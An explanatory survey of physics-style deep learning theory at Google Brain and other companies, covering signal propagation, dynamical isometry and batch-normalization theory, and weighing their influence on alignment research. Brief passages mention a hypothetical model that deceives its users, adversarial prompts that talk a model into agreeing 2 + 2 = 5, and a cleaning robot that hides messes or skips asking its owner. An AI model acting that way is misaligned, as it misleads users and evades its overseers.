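# Physics-style deep learning theory teams in technology companies and their influence on AI alignment

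## The teams, the physics they brought and how to judge their influence

Deep learning is the part of artificial intelligence that trains large neural networks on data. From about 2016 several technology companies employed physicists who tried to explain why it works. These theorists treated a network much as a physicist treats a gas, as many interacting parts whose overall behaviour can be simple even when nobody can follow each part. Google Brain, a research group inside Google, was an early centre. Facebook, Microsoft, OpenAI and a few smaller firms had theorists too.

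AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, or to detect when they do not. It developed in some of the same companies over the same years. It is hard to tell from outside whether the physicists' theory changed it, because a theorist can work beside a safety researcher, or write a paper with one, without sharing any of the theory.

### A network small enough to compute by hand

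A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output, such as a label, by repeating one step. Bahri, Kadmon and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Learning*, write the step for layer $l$ as

$$h^l = W^l x^{l-1} + b^l, \qquad x^l = \phi(h^l).$$

Here $x^{l-1}$ is the list of numbers from the previous layer. The entries of $W^l$ are the weights, and $b^l$ holds the biases, which shift each sum up or down. The function $\phi$ is the nonlinearity. A common choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinearity, any number of layers would reduce to a single linear map. Each entry of $x^l$ is the output of one neuron. The number $n$ of neurons in a layer is the width, and the number $L$ of layers is the depth.

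As an example, a network with one input, a hidden layer of two ReLU neurons and an output that adds up what it receives has $n = 2$ and $L = 2$. Its biases are zero here. Engineers normally draw the starting weights at random, and the draw, together with the rule behind it, is the initialization. In this example, it gives hidden weights of 0.5 and −1 and output weights of 0.4 and 0.3. For the input 2, the hidden neurons receive 1 and −2, ReLU turns these into 1 and 0, and the output is 0.4. If the right answer is 1, the loss, which is half the squared error, is ½(0.4 − 1)² = 0.18.

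Gradient descent calculates how steeply the loss changes with each weight, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The slope is −0.6 for the first output weight and −0.48 for the first hidden weight. The other two slopes are zero because the second neuron is switched off. With a step size, or learning rate, of 0.1, the two weights move to 0.46 and 0.548, the output rises to about 0.504 and the loss falls to about 0.123. Training repeats this over many examples. The learning rate, the width, the depth and the spread of the random starting weights are hyperparameters, which people choose and gradient descent doesn't change.

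Every step of that calculation can be inspected, and the same is true for full-size networks. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and biases, which take up about 700 gigabytes. Roberts (2021), in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, points out that a person who has all of them can compute any output but still cannot explain it. Individual weights and biases are the wrong variables for understanding what the network does.

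### What makes a theory physics-style

Physicists face the same difficulty with a litre of air, and they get round it by not tracking individual molecules. The simplest version for networks is one neuron that computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, $h = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$. Draw the weights independently with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2/n$. Averaged over many draws, $h$ is zero and $h^2$ equals $\sigma^2$ times the mean of the squared inputs, at any width $n$. As $n$ grows, the distribution of $h$ also approaches a bell curve, by the central limit theorem, and a bell curve is completely described by its mean and variance. Theorists therefore average over random networks, and they take the width to infinity because the averages become exact there. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, compare such limits to the ideal gas law,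 which physicists derive for infinitely many particles and which describes real parcels of gas well.

Real networks have finite width, so theorists start with the infinite-width value of a quantity and add a correction proportional to $1/n$, then a smaller one proportional to $1/n^2$, stopping when the answer is good enough. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021) is a textbook built on this procedure, in the hope that "nearly-simple phenomena in practice should correspond to nearly-simple effective theories". An effective theory is an approximation that keeps only the few quantities that matter at a given scale.

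Then the theorist checks the result against a real network. Simon and colleagues note that this step is unusually easy in deep learning, because the rule that changes the weights is known exactly and every weight can be recorded at every moment. In one experiment they reproduce, a network only 200 neurons wide shows both behaviors that infinite-width theory distinguishes. Its weights reorganize during training when its output is multiplied by a small number, and barely move when the multiplier is large.

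Roberts, a physicist who had worked on black holes, uses a counting argument in his essay to explain why methods made for gases should suit neural networks. There are 2⁹ = 512 black-and-white images of nine pixels, and they can be sorted into two classes in 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, ways, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. If every sorting were equally likely, knowing the labels of some images would not help predict the rest, and no algorithm could do better than memorize. This is the no-free-lunch theorem, and it implies that learning is possible only because the tasks people care about have structure.

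According to Roberts, physics avoided the same problem. A theory of $N$ particles in which any group may interact has about $2^N$ adjustable strengths, and measuring them would take roughly every experiment that anyone could perform. If at most $k$ particles can interact at once, the number of strengths falls to order $N^k$. If only neighbours on a grid can interact, it falls to order $N$. If the strength must also be the same everywhere, a few numbers are enough. For most experiments with light and matter, the electric charge is enough. Roberts calls this reduction in adjustable strengths sparsity.

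Roberts then makes the same count for networks. When the weights are drawn at random, the joint probability distribution of the outputs on $M$ training examples generally takes on the order of $2^M$ numbers to specify. At infinite width, about $M^2$ numbers are enough, because the distribution is Gaussian and depends only on how pairs of outputs vary together. The first correction in $1/n$, where $n$ is the width, adds dependence on groups of four outputs and requires about $M^4$ numbers. By this count, infinitely wide networks are among the simplest. They are too simple, however, because their internal representations stay fixed during training. Roberts hopes the first correction will address this.

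The analogy is imperfect because physicists observe that the laws of nature are sparse, whereas the network's sparsity comes from the theorist's choice of limit. Counting correlations also doesn't explain what in the data makes cats separable from dogs. Five years later, Simon and colleagues still list a theory of natural data among the open problems.

Computer scientists had long looked for guarantees about learning that hold for any data. A standard measure of a family of models is its VC dimension $d$, the largest number of points that the family can label in all $2^d$ possible ways. According to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), the expected error on new data exceeds the error on $m$ training examples by at most a term of order $\sqrt{d \log m / m}$. When $d$ is far larger than $m$, that bound allows any error. Real networks seem to be in this position. *Understanding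 deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reported that many of them fit training sets with random labels perfectly, which makes bounds of this type trivial. Physicists instead assume a particular model of the data and compute the typical error, including constant factors. In early calculations of this kind, described in *High-dimensional learning of narrow neural networks* (2024), a model jumped to perfect generalization as the number of examples grew, whereas worst-case bounds showed only smooth improvement.

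*Statistical physics of linear and bilinear inference problems* (2016) states that worst-case analysis is impossible with the physicists' tools, which describe typical behaviour. *Machine learning and the physical sciences* (2019) treats typical-case and worst-case analysis as complementary. The lack of worst-case analysis may be a serious limitation for alignment, because the failures that worry safety researchers are often rare, and a theory can describe typical behaviour accurately and still miss them.

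### Who the theorists were

Many of them came from the more abstract areas of physics. Surya Ganguli, a Stanford professor whose doctoral thesis was on string theory, spent one day a week at Google Brain from February 2017 to March 2020 and joined Facebook's AI laboratory in June 2020. Jaehoon Lee joined Google Brain through its residency programme in 2017, after a doctorate and a postdoctoral position in high-energy theory. According to Meta AI's *Sho Yaida*, Yaida studied black holes and then glasses before he took up "the physics of machine learning" at Facebook. Jared Kaplan spent fifteen years as an academic physicist and then worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Jared Kaplan*.

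According to his personal site, danintheory, Daniel Roberts earned a physics doctorate at MIT, then worked at Facebook's laboratory and later at Diffeo, a start-up that Salesforce bought in 2019. The Hertz Foundation's *How Hertz Helped an AI Company Take Shape* (2022) recounts that he had founded Diffeo with two other Hertz fellows, John Frank and Max Kleiman-Weiner.

Others used the same methods without training in physics. Greg Yang, who led the infinite-width work at Microsoft, is a mathematician, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Greg Yang*. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who led a Google Brain team with interests in machine learning, physics and neuroscience, earned his doctorate in a centre for theoretical neuroscience, according to his speaker biography for the ICLR conference. The word "physics" in a team's name also doesn't necessarily mean that its members are physicists. Microsoft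 Research's *Physics of AGI*, for example, introduces a group that studies how intelligence emerges in language models.

| Company | Years documented | Leading people | Training, where documented | Main line of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Brain | 2017–2023 | Yasaman Bahri, Ganguli, Lee, Jeffrey Pennington, Samuel Schoenholz, Sohl-Dickstein | Bahri: condensed matter physics; Ganguli, Lee: high-energy theory; Sohl-Dickstein: theoretical neuroscience | Signals in random networks; infinite-width limits |
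| Google DeepMind | 2024–2025 | Lee (to June 2024), Bahri | As above | Science of large-scale training; learning dynamics |
| Facebook (now Meta) | 2019–2022 | Yaida, Ganguli (from June 2020) | Yaida: black holes, glasses | Effective theory of finite-width networks |
| Microsoft | 2022 | Yang, Edward Hu | Yang: mathematics | Infinite-width theory for tuning large models |
| OpenAI | 2020–2022 | Kaplan (GPT-3); Jakub Pachocki and others (with Yang) | Kaplan: high-energy physics | Scaling laws; tests of Yang's tuning method |
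| Diffeo, then Salesforce | 2012–2021 | Roberts | Theoretical physics | Start-up software; later, effective theory |
| Imbue | 2026 | Jamie Simon | – | A programme for a general theory of training |

Some of these rows are hardly teams. Roberts held a post at MIT alongside his job at Salesforce, and Simon has one at Berkeley alongside his work at Imbue. Both wrote their theory mostly with people outside the company. Google Brain comes closest to a standing group. The review by Bahri and colleagues has six authors, five of whom listed Google Brain as their affiliation.

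### Safety teams, and what the theorists were aiming at

A safety team is a group inside a company whose stated task is alignment or preventing serious harm from AI. Around 2016, such groups were tiny or just forming. At Google Brain, a few individuals were interested in safety, including Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who that year helped write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a list of research questions about accidents in machine learning. Today a safety team can be a department with its own leader and recruitment. For example, Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, led by Rohin Shah, aims to reduce existential risks from AI and has been hiring for several roles, according to posts shared by Nanda.

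The theorists gave other reasons for their work. Bahri and colleagues wanted a theory "powerful enough to guide a wide set of engineering design choices". Meta AI announced the textbook by Roberts and Yaida in *Advancing AI theory with a first-principles understanding of deep neural networks* (2021), which promised less trial and error and "vastly more powerful AI models". In 2022 Microsoft's *µTransfer* offered faster research on enormous networks. The essay by Roberts mentions existential risk only once, in a footnote suggesting that anyone who imagines an AI with unlimited computing power should also imagine the universe it would have to live in. By 2026 this had changed, and Simon and colleagues name safety as one of their three reasons for wanting a theory and list "rigorous foundations for AI safety work" among its goals. These statements show only what the theorists intended, and theory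 is often used for purposes other than the one it was made for.

### Three tests of influence

Influence on alignment could mean several things, and each needs its own evidence. One is organizational closeness, which means whether theorists and safety researchers shared an employer, a group or a manager. CVs and affiliations show most of this. Another is shared authorship, which author lists show directly.

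The demanding test of influence is whether a later alignment result depends on the theory. A result depends on the theory if its derivation, method or experimental design uses an equation, limit or measured quantity that the theory supplied, so that the result would fail or look different without it. A citation in an introduction does not meet this test, and neither does help with training. Suppose a company uses infinite-width theory to choose the learning rate for a model, and its safety team then finds that the model deceives its users. The theory made the model cheaper to build, but the team would presumably have found the same thing if engineers had found that learning rate by trial and error.

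Alignment work can be close to a physics-style theory team, and share authors with it, without depending on its theory. Companies hire physicists for their mathematics, their programming and their habit of checking predictions, which are also useful on projects unrelated to wide networks. An author may contribute code, computing time or supervision. People also change subject. Lee's list of papers includes work on infinite width and a 2023 paper on how to talk a language model into agreeing that 2 + 2 = 5. The 2023 paper studies the reliability of AI systems using adversarial prompts, which don't require a large-width expansion. Company names can also be misleading. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) had five co-authors at OpenAI, a company with safety researchers on its staff, but the paper is about tuning hyperparameters.

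Dependence can also hold where the other two fail, because anyone can use a published formula. Simon and colleagues mention a possible example, a set of methods for data attribution, which means tracing a model's behaviour back to particular training examples. These methods rely on the neural tangent kernel, a measure of similarity between inputs that came out of infinite-width theory. They depend on that theory regardless of where their developers worked. Whether a given use counts as alignment work depends on what the researcher is trying to find out about the model.

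## Signal propagation in random networks at Google Brain, 2016 to 2019

Google Brain's first physics-style results were about untrained networks. In 2016 engineers wanted deeper networks but often could not train them, because the gradients that reached the early layers were far too small or far too large. *The Mean-Field View of Deep Learning*, an online review of this research, traces the problem to Sepp Hochreiter's 1991 analysis of recurrent networks. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio proposed giving each weight an initial variance of 2 divided by the sum of the widths of the two layers it connects. This keeps signals and gradients roughly the same size from layer to layer if the activation function is close to linear. The physicists redid this calculation for curved activation functions and worked out how many layers a signal can cross before it fades.

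### The variance recursion

The calculation starts from the same layer-to-layer step as before, $h^l = W^l \phi(h^{l-1}) + b^l$. The numbers in $h^l$ are the pre-activations, the sums that neurons receive before the nonlinearity acts on them. The weights are again independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2/n$, and the biases have mean zero and variance $\sigma_b^2$. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, followed the mean squared pre-activation through such a network:

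$$q^l = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^l\right)^2.$$

As with the single neuron earlier, averaging over the weights leaves $\sigma_w^2$ times the mean squared input, because products of two different weights average to zero. The inputs here are the values $\phi(h_j^{l-1})$ from the previous layer, and the biases add $\sigma_b^2$. In a wide layer the pre-activations follow a bell curve with mean zero and variance $q^{l-1}$, so the mean over neurons equals an average over a standard Gaussian variable $z$:

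$$q^l = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}_z\left[\phi\left(\sqrt{q^{l-1}}\,z\right)^2\right] + \sigma_b^2.$$

The variance recursion replaces millions of random weights with one number per layer. Physicists call this kind of approximation a mean field theory because each neuron responds only to an average over the others.

Poole and colleagues studied it mainly for tanh, an S-shaped nonlinearity that maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. With tanh, $q^l$ settles at a fixed point $q^*$, often within four layers, whatever the size of the input. Without biases and with $\sigma_w$ below 1, the fixed point is zero and every input shrinks toward it. With $\sigma_w$ above 1, the network expands small inputs and contracts large ones until they reach a common size. So after a few layers, the size of a signal carries almost no information about the input, but a deep tanh network can still carry information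 about how one input relates to another.

### The factor χ and the two phases

Take two inputs that differ slightly. At each neuron the nonlinearity multiplies the difference by its slope, $\phi'(h)$, and the next set of weights then multiplies the squared length of the difference by $\sigma_w^2$ on average. Over one layer, the squared distance between the two signals therefore changes by the factor

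$$\chi = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}_z\left[\phi'\left(\sqrt{q^*}\,z\right)^2\right].$$

Gradients travel in the opposite direction, from the loss back towards the input. Let $\delta_i^l$ be the slope of the loss with respect to the pre-activation $h_i^l$. The chain rule gives

$$\delta_i^l = \phi'(h_i^l)\sum_j W_{ji}^{l+1}\,\delta_j^{l+1}.$$

Squaring this and averaging over the weights, as before, yields a recursion for the mean squared gradient $g^l$:

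$$g^l = \chi\, g^{l+1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad g^l = \chi^{\,L-l}\, g^L.$$

The same $\chi$ thus controls how far apart neighbouring inputs move in the forward pass and how much the gradient grows in the backward pass. The backward calculation also assumes that the weights used in the backward pass are independent of those used in the forward pass, although they are the same weights. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Information Propagation*, made this assumption and then measured gradients in random networks 240 layers deep and 300 neurons wide. The gradients shrank or grew exponentially at close to the predicted rates, with some deviation near $\chi = 1$ that they attributed to finite width. Greg Yang later proved that the assumption gives the right answer for a wide range of architectures.

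When $\chi$ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, where all inputs converge on the same internal signal and gradients vanish. When $\chi$ is above 1, a tanh network is in the chaotic phase, where nearly identical inputs drift apart until the angle between them reaches a fixed value, and gradients explode. The network is critical when $\chi = 1$. For tanh networks, the critical settings form a curve because a larger weight variance requires a larger bias variance to balance it.

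Away from the boundary, the squared gradient changes by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) every $\xi = 1/|\ln\chi|$ layers. This depth scale becomes infinite at the boundary.

### A ReLU network without biases

$\chi$ is easy to calculate for ReLU. The slope is 1 for positive pre-activations and 0 for negative ones, and the pre-activations follow a bell curve centred on zero, so half of the neurons have each slope. The average squared slope is therefore ½, and $\chi = \sigma_w^2/2$. With $\sigma_w^2 = 1.8$, $\chi$ is 0.9, and $0.9^{50}$ is about 0.005.

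| $\sigma_w^2$ | $\chi$ | Depth scale, in layers | Squared gradient after 50 layers | After 200 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.9 | 9.5 | 0.005 of its size | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its size |
| 2.0 | 1 | infinite | unchanged | unchanged |
| 2.2 | 1.1 | 10.5 | 117 times larger | 190 million times larger |

A 10% change in the weight variance hardly matters in a five-layer network but ruins a 200-layer one. Glorot and Bengio's rule, applied to layers of equal width, sets $\sigma_w^2 = 1$. For ReLU, this gives $\chi = ½$, so over 50 layers the squared gradient falls to about 10⁻¹⁵ of its original size.

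Unlike tanh, ReLU never saturates, so without biases the variance recursion is $q^l = (\sigma_w^2/2)\,q^{l-1}$, and the signal shrinks or grows at the same rate as the gradient. Changing $\sigma_w$ rescales the signals without changing the angles between inputs. Bahri and colleagues therefore describe the transition in ReLU networks as one between bounded and unbounded signals. Schoenholz and colleagues had left ReLU out of their theory because the recursion can lack a fixed point.

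### What deep random networks can compute

Poole and colleagues asked why depth helps, given that a network with one hidden layer can approximate almost any function if it is wide enough. Earlier researchers had found particular functions that a deep network can compute with few neurons but a shallow network can compute only with exponentially many. Those functions might have been unusual, so Poole and colleagues studied typical functions, which they defined as those computed by networks with random weights.

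They fed a circle of inputs into random tanh networks with 1,000 neurons per layer and tracked how its shape changed. In the chaotic phase, each layer multiplies the length of the curve by about $\sqrt{\chi}$, so at $\chi = 1.5$ ten layers make it almost eight times longer. Stretching alone would flatten the curve, since a larger circle bends less sharply, but the nonlinearity adds new bends at every layer. The curvature therefore settles at a constant value while the length keeps growing, so the total bending grows exponentially with depth. The simulations closely matched the formulas.

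A shallow network cannot lengthen the curve as much as a deep one. The paper proves that, for a nonlinearity that never decreases and stays within fixed bounds, one hidden layer can lengthen the curve at most in proportion to the square root of its width, whatever its weights. The paper also reports an attempt to reproduce a random function from the outputs of random networks. Deeper networks came closer, but widening a single hidden layer to 10,000 neurons did not reduce the error on the rapidly varying parts of the function.

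This is good evidence that deeper networks can compute more complex functions, but weaker evidence about why deep learning works, because a complex function is not necessarily useful. Bahri and colleagues concede that much more theory is needed to explain when deep networks efficiently express the natural functions that people want them to learn.

### Trainable depth and dropout

Schoenholz and colleagues used the same equations to make a practical prediction. They reasoned that a network can learn only if differences between inputs survive to the last layer and gradients survive to the first. The correlation $c^l$ between two signals approaches its final value exponentially, over a depth scale $\xi_c$. This scale equals $1/|\ln\chi|$ in the ordered phase, and a similar formula applies in the chaotic phase, with the average slope taken over two partly correlated signals. Once the correlation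 has reached its final value, similar and dissimilar pairs of inputs can no longer be told apart at the last layer.

The experiments used tanh networks with 10 to 300 layers and weight variances from 1 to 4, trained on two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects in ten classes). Training succeeded when the depth was less than about $6\,\xi_c$ and failed in deeper networks. This limit did not obviously depend on the dataset, the length of training or the optimizer (the rule for turning gradients into weight changes).

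The theory gives $\xi_c$, but the factor of 6 comes from the experiments. At that depth the difference between signals has shrunk by a factor of about 400, and the authors remarked that it would be interesting to understand why networks can still be trained after so much shrinkage. *The Mean-Field View of Deep Learning* states the condition as "if and only if", which is stronger than the evidence supports. The networks were poor classifiers by the standards of the time. They fitted the training images perfectly and reached 98% accuracy on new MNIST digits, but only 55% on new CIFAR-10 photographs. The authors stressed that they were testing whether the networks could be trained and had not tried to achieve high accuracy.

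More surprisingly, they found that switching off just 1% of neurons with dropout limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers. Dropout is a common technique that switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step to discourage memorization. Two copies of the same input then pass through different sets of neurons and come out slightly different. Perfect correlation is therefore no longer a fixed point, and the sharp boundary between order and chaos disappears, along with the infinite depth scale.

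Experiments with dropout also separated two explanations of trainability that usually give the same prediction, one based on the size of gradients and the other on correlations between inputs. Near the old critical point, a network with dropout keeps its gradients at a stable size, but correlations between inputs still decay. If only gradient size mattered, very deep networks should have trained there. They did not, and the trainable region followed $\xi_c$, the depth scale of the decay in correlations.

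### Dynamical isometry

Setting $\chi = 1$ controls an average, and an average can hide a lot. The end-to-end effect of a small change in the input is a matrix, the input-output Jacobian:

$$J = D^L W^L \cdots D^2 W^2\, D^1 W^1,$$

where $D^l$ holds the slopes $\phi'(h_i^l)$ on its diagonal. The singular values of $J$ are the factors by which it stretches different directions. The mean of their squares is $\chi^L$, so at criticality it is 1. A matrix that stretches one direction a hundredfold and crushes most of the others can also have a mean of 1.

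In *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017) noted that earlier initializations had mostly aimed to control the mean squared singular value of the network's input-output Jacobian. They sought dynamical isometry, a stricter condition in which every singular value is close to 1. Backpropagation then approximately preserves the length of every error signal and the angle between any two.

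To find which networks can satisfy it, the authors used free probability, a branch of mathematics that deals with products of large random matrices. It assigns each matrix a function called the S-transform, and the S-transform of a product of matrices is the product of their S-transforms. The distribution of singular values for 200 layers can therefore be calculated from the distribution for one. In a critical network with Gaussian weights, the largest squared singular value grows in proportion to depth. For a linear network with $L$ layers it is about $eL$, or roughly 540 at 200 layers, even though the mean squared singular value is still exactly 1.

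Orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate signals without stretching them, remove the problem in a linear network. With a nonlinearity, the outcome depends on the fraction $p$ of neurons whose slope is 1. For critical networks with orthogonal weights, and a nonlinearity whose slope is either 0 or 1, the largest squared singular value at large depth is approximately

$$s_{\max}^2 \approx \frac{1-p}{p}\, e L.$$

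In a ReLU network $p$ is always ½, so the growth with depth is unavoidable. A hard-tanh network is linear between −1 and 1 and flat outside, so small signals stay in the linear part and $p$ can be made arbitrarily close to 1. For $L$ layers, a value of about $1 - 1/L$ is enough to prevent the growth. Gaussian weights cannot prevent it with either nonlinearity.

Pennington and colleagues then trained networks 200 layers deep and 400 neurons wide on CIFAR-10. All were critical, so any difference between them came from the rest of the singular value distribution. Tanh networks with orthogonal weights and $\sigma_w^2 = 1.05$ learned several orders of magnitude faster than ReLU networks with each of four optimizers, and their training time grew only as the square root of depth. The team also tracked the singular values during training, which few of these papers did. Isometry lasted for some time.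 Starting slightly away from perfect isometry preserved good conditioning for longer than starting with it exactly, and gave the fastest learning and the highest accuracy on new images.

### Convolutional networks with 10,000 layers

Engineers working with images used convolutional networks rather than fully connected ones. Convolutional networks apply the same small filter at every position of a picture. The deepest of them relied on residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and batch normalization, which rescales signals during training. In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018) wanted to know whether these additions made networks better or only made them trainable.

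They found the same boundary between order and chaos as in fully connected networks, with the number of channels (the filters in each layer) in place of width. Orthogonal filters again helped greatly. A 4,000-layer network trained on MNIST had less than 60% accuracy after 90,000 steps with Gaussian weights initialized at this boundary, but reached 95% after 10,000 steps with orthogonal weights.

Random filters also blur the image, because each one averages over neighbouring positions and the effect accumulates over thousands of layers. In the theory, each spatial frequency has its own depth scale, and only patterns with minimal spatial structure survive indefinitely. In experiments, networks with orthogonal filters reached 100% accuracy on their training images at nearly every depth, but their accuracy on new images fell as layers were added, to about 70% at 2,048 layers. Delta-Orthogonal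 initialization addresses this by putting all of the initial weight variance at the centre of each filter, so that a layer initially passes each position through without mixing in its neighbours. With this initialization, networks of 10,000 layers reached 99% accuracy on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10, and the number of passes through the data did not increase with depth.

Accuracy on new images stopped improving after tens or hundreds of layers, so there was no practical need for 10,000. A 50-layer network that kept the images at full resolution reached 89.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues concluded that residual connections and batch normalization probably improve models' performance as well as making them easier to train. The experiment is most valuable as a test of the theory, because it separated trainability from performance. It also had a small effect on engineering, since the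 orthogonal filters became an option in TensorFlow, Google's software for building neural networks.

### Why batch normalization makes gradients explode

Batch normalization takes the pre-activations of one neuron over a batch of training examples, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Its inventors, Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy, conjectured in 2015 that it might keep the singular values of each layer's Jacobian close to 1. Yang, Pennington and colleagues proved in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (2019) that batch normalization drives these values away from 1 in deep random networks. Yang was at Microsoft Research and his four co-authors were at Google Brain.

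The reason is easiest to see for a large batch. After normalization a pre-activation $z$ has variance 1. The nonlinearity multiplies the squared gradient by $\mathbb{E}[\phi'(z)^2]$ on average. The next normalization divides by the standard deviation of the new signals, which multiplies the squared gradient by one over the variance of $\phi(z)$. The growth per layer is therefore

$$\lambda = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\phi'(z)^2]}{\mathrm{Var}[\phi(z)]}.$$

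For a Gaussian variable, the variance of a function never exceeds its mean squared slope, and the two are equal only when the function is a straight line. So $\lambda$ is above 1 for every nonlinearity. For ReLU, the mean squared slope is ½ and the variance is $(\pi-1)/2\pi$, which gives $\lambda = \pi/(\pi-1)$, or about 1.467. Over 50 layers, the squared gradient grows roughly 200 million times. Changing $\sigma_w$ does not slow this growth, because the normalization cancels it.

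Yang and colleagues proved the general result for finite batches, where even a linear network has a growth factor of $(B-2)/(B-3)$ for a batch of $B$ examples. Their proof assumes that all examples in a batch end up in symmetric positions relative to one another. Simulations supported this assumption for ReLU, tanh and most other nonlinearities in use, but it fails for some nonlinearities that grow very fast.

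In their experiments, batch-normalized ReLU networks deeper than about 50 layers could not learn MNIST at any batch size. Surprisingly, networks of 10 to 50 layers trained despite enormous initial gradients. The researchers recorded the first ten training steps and found that a single step changed the gradients substantially. The exploding gradients produce very large weights in the early layers, and batch normalization then shrinks the gradients of those weights in proportion to their size. The gradients become fairly even in networks of moderate depth, but in deeper ones the early layers' gradients become so small that those layers barely change.

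Keeping the nonlinearity nearly linear at the start of training raised the trainable depth considerably, as did enlarging the small constant that engineers add to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. After the Google Brain papers, *Towards Training Without Depth Limits* (2023) returned to the problem of using batch normalization without gradient explosion.

The theorem covers fewer practical networks than its wording suggests, because most very deep networks with batch normalization also have residual connections, to which it does not apply. Other researchers had found that batch normalization improves gradients in residual networks. The result also complicates the earlier account of trainability. The decay of correlations limited depth in networks with dropout, whereas the growth of gradients limited it in networks with batch normalization, and the best-fitting limit was 16 depth scales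 instead of 6. The theory predicts both quantities accurately, but experiments were needed to show which one limited depth and how large an effect a network could have and still train.

### The mapping to statistical field theory

The variance recursion treats each layer as if it received exactly the average signal. In a real network, a layer whose signals happen to be slightly larger than average passes larger signals to the next. Schoenholz, Pennington and Sohl-Dickstein (2017), in *A Correspondence Between Random Neural Networks and Statistical Field Theory*, found a description that includes these fluctuations.

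For a single input, fix the signals in layer $l-1$. The pre-activations in layer $l$ are then independent Gaussian variables with variance

$$v^l = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{n}\sum_j \phi(h_j^{l-1})^2 + \sigma_b^2.$$

This is exact at any width. Multiplying the probabilities for all layers gives the probability of a whole configuration of signals, with no weights left in it:

$$P(h^1,\dots,h^L) \propto \exp\left[-\frac12\sum_{l}\left(\frac{|h^l|^2}{v^l} + n\ln v^l\right)\right].$$

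The form resembles that of the Ising model, a standard physics model of a magnet. In the Ising model, atoms sit on a chain or grid, each atom's spin points up or down, and the energy depends on whether neighbouring spins match. The probability of an arrangement falls exponentially with its energy. Here each layer is a site on a chain, the vector $h^l$ is its spin, and each layer interacts only with its neighbours. Replacing $v^l$ by its average removes the interactions between sites and recovers the theory of Poole and colleagues.

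This lets researchers use the methods that physicists have developed for such chains. The paper finds the most probable configuration, expands the energy around it for large $n$, and calculates the size of the fluctuations and how far they spread. For a linear network they spread over $\sigma_w/(1-\sigma_w^2)$ layers, or about 9.5 at $\sigma_w^2 = 0.9$. This is almost the same as the depth scale for $\chi = 0.9$ in the table above, and it too becomes infinite at criticality. Treating the layer number as a continuous position then gives an effective field theory, whose energy depends only on the fluctuation at each point and how fast it varies with depth. Spectra from 200 random networks, each 1,024 layers deep and 200 neurons wide, agreed closely with the predictions for both linear and ReLU networks.

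To reach this result, the authors joined the last layer to the first in a ring, which removes the input and the output, and considered one signal at a time. They hoped that networks would fall into universality classes, families with the same large-scale behaviour despite differences in detail, so that a designer could choose a family first and settle the details later, but they did not identify any. Their more lasting contribution was an approach to calculating the $1/n$ corrections, which physicists at Google and Facebook later worked out systematically.

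### What the theory leaves out, and what it was for

All of these calculations describe a network before training. The field-theory paper includes a term for the training data in its general formula, but sets it to zero and leaves it for later. When the experimenters looked beyond the first training step, they found behaviour that the initial state did not determine, such as the sudden rebalancing of gradients under batch normalization.

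A random network has no learned features. In a fully connected one, the equations depend on an input only through its length and its angles to other inputs, so they give the same results for a photograph of a cat and a patch of noise of the same length. Schoenholz and colleagues presented it as a strength that their depth limit does not depend on the data, and it is one for choosing an initialization. But quantities fixed before training do not show what a trained model has learned or what it will do in an unusual situation. Some alignment theorists nevertheless found uses for these papers from 2022 on.

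Poole and colleagues wanted to explain the expressive power of depth. Schoenholz and colleagues hoped their paper on trainable depth would "inform practical architectural decisions". Pennington and colleagues suggested considering the whole distribution of singular values when designing networks, and Yang and colleagues wanted researchers to design networks "more effectively and deliberately". Yang later studied how training settings should change with width, which led to the tuning method µP. None of the six research papers lists safety as an aim.

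The closest connection to AI alignment is a sentence in the review by Bahri and colleagues that lists adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a network fail, among the phenomena that mean field theory had helped explain. The link is plausible because the largest singular value of the Jacobian measures how much a tiny change in the input can alter the output. However, the papers on dynamical isometry used singular values only to make networks train faster. Justin Gilmer and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who both worked on trainable depth, wrote about adversarial examples separately.

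## Physicists and safety researchers as co-authors at Google Brain, 2016 to 2019

The first signal-propagation paper, by Poole and colleagues, appeared in June 2016. That month, three members of Google Brain and three outside researchers published an agenda for AI safety, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). It described five research problems about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. The running example is an office cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to finish sooner, hide messes instead of removing them, throw away a phone because asking its owner takes time, try a wet mop on an electrical outlet, or work on a factory floor as it would in an office. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) described the list as a commonly cited taxonomy.

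Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané gave Google Brain as their affiliation on the safety paper. So did Samuel Schoenholz and Justin Gilmer, who wrote about trainable depth five months later as members of its residency programme. Theorists and safety researchers therefore shared an employer and a team, though they may not have worked in the same building. The acknowledgements give little sign of closer contact. The safety paper thanks 29 people by name, including Ian Goodfellow and the physicist Jared Kaplan, but nobody who wrote the signal-propagation papers. Schoenholz and colleagues thank four researchers for discussions, none of whom wrote the safety paper.

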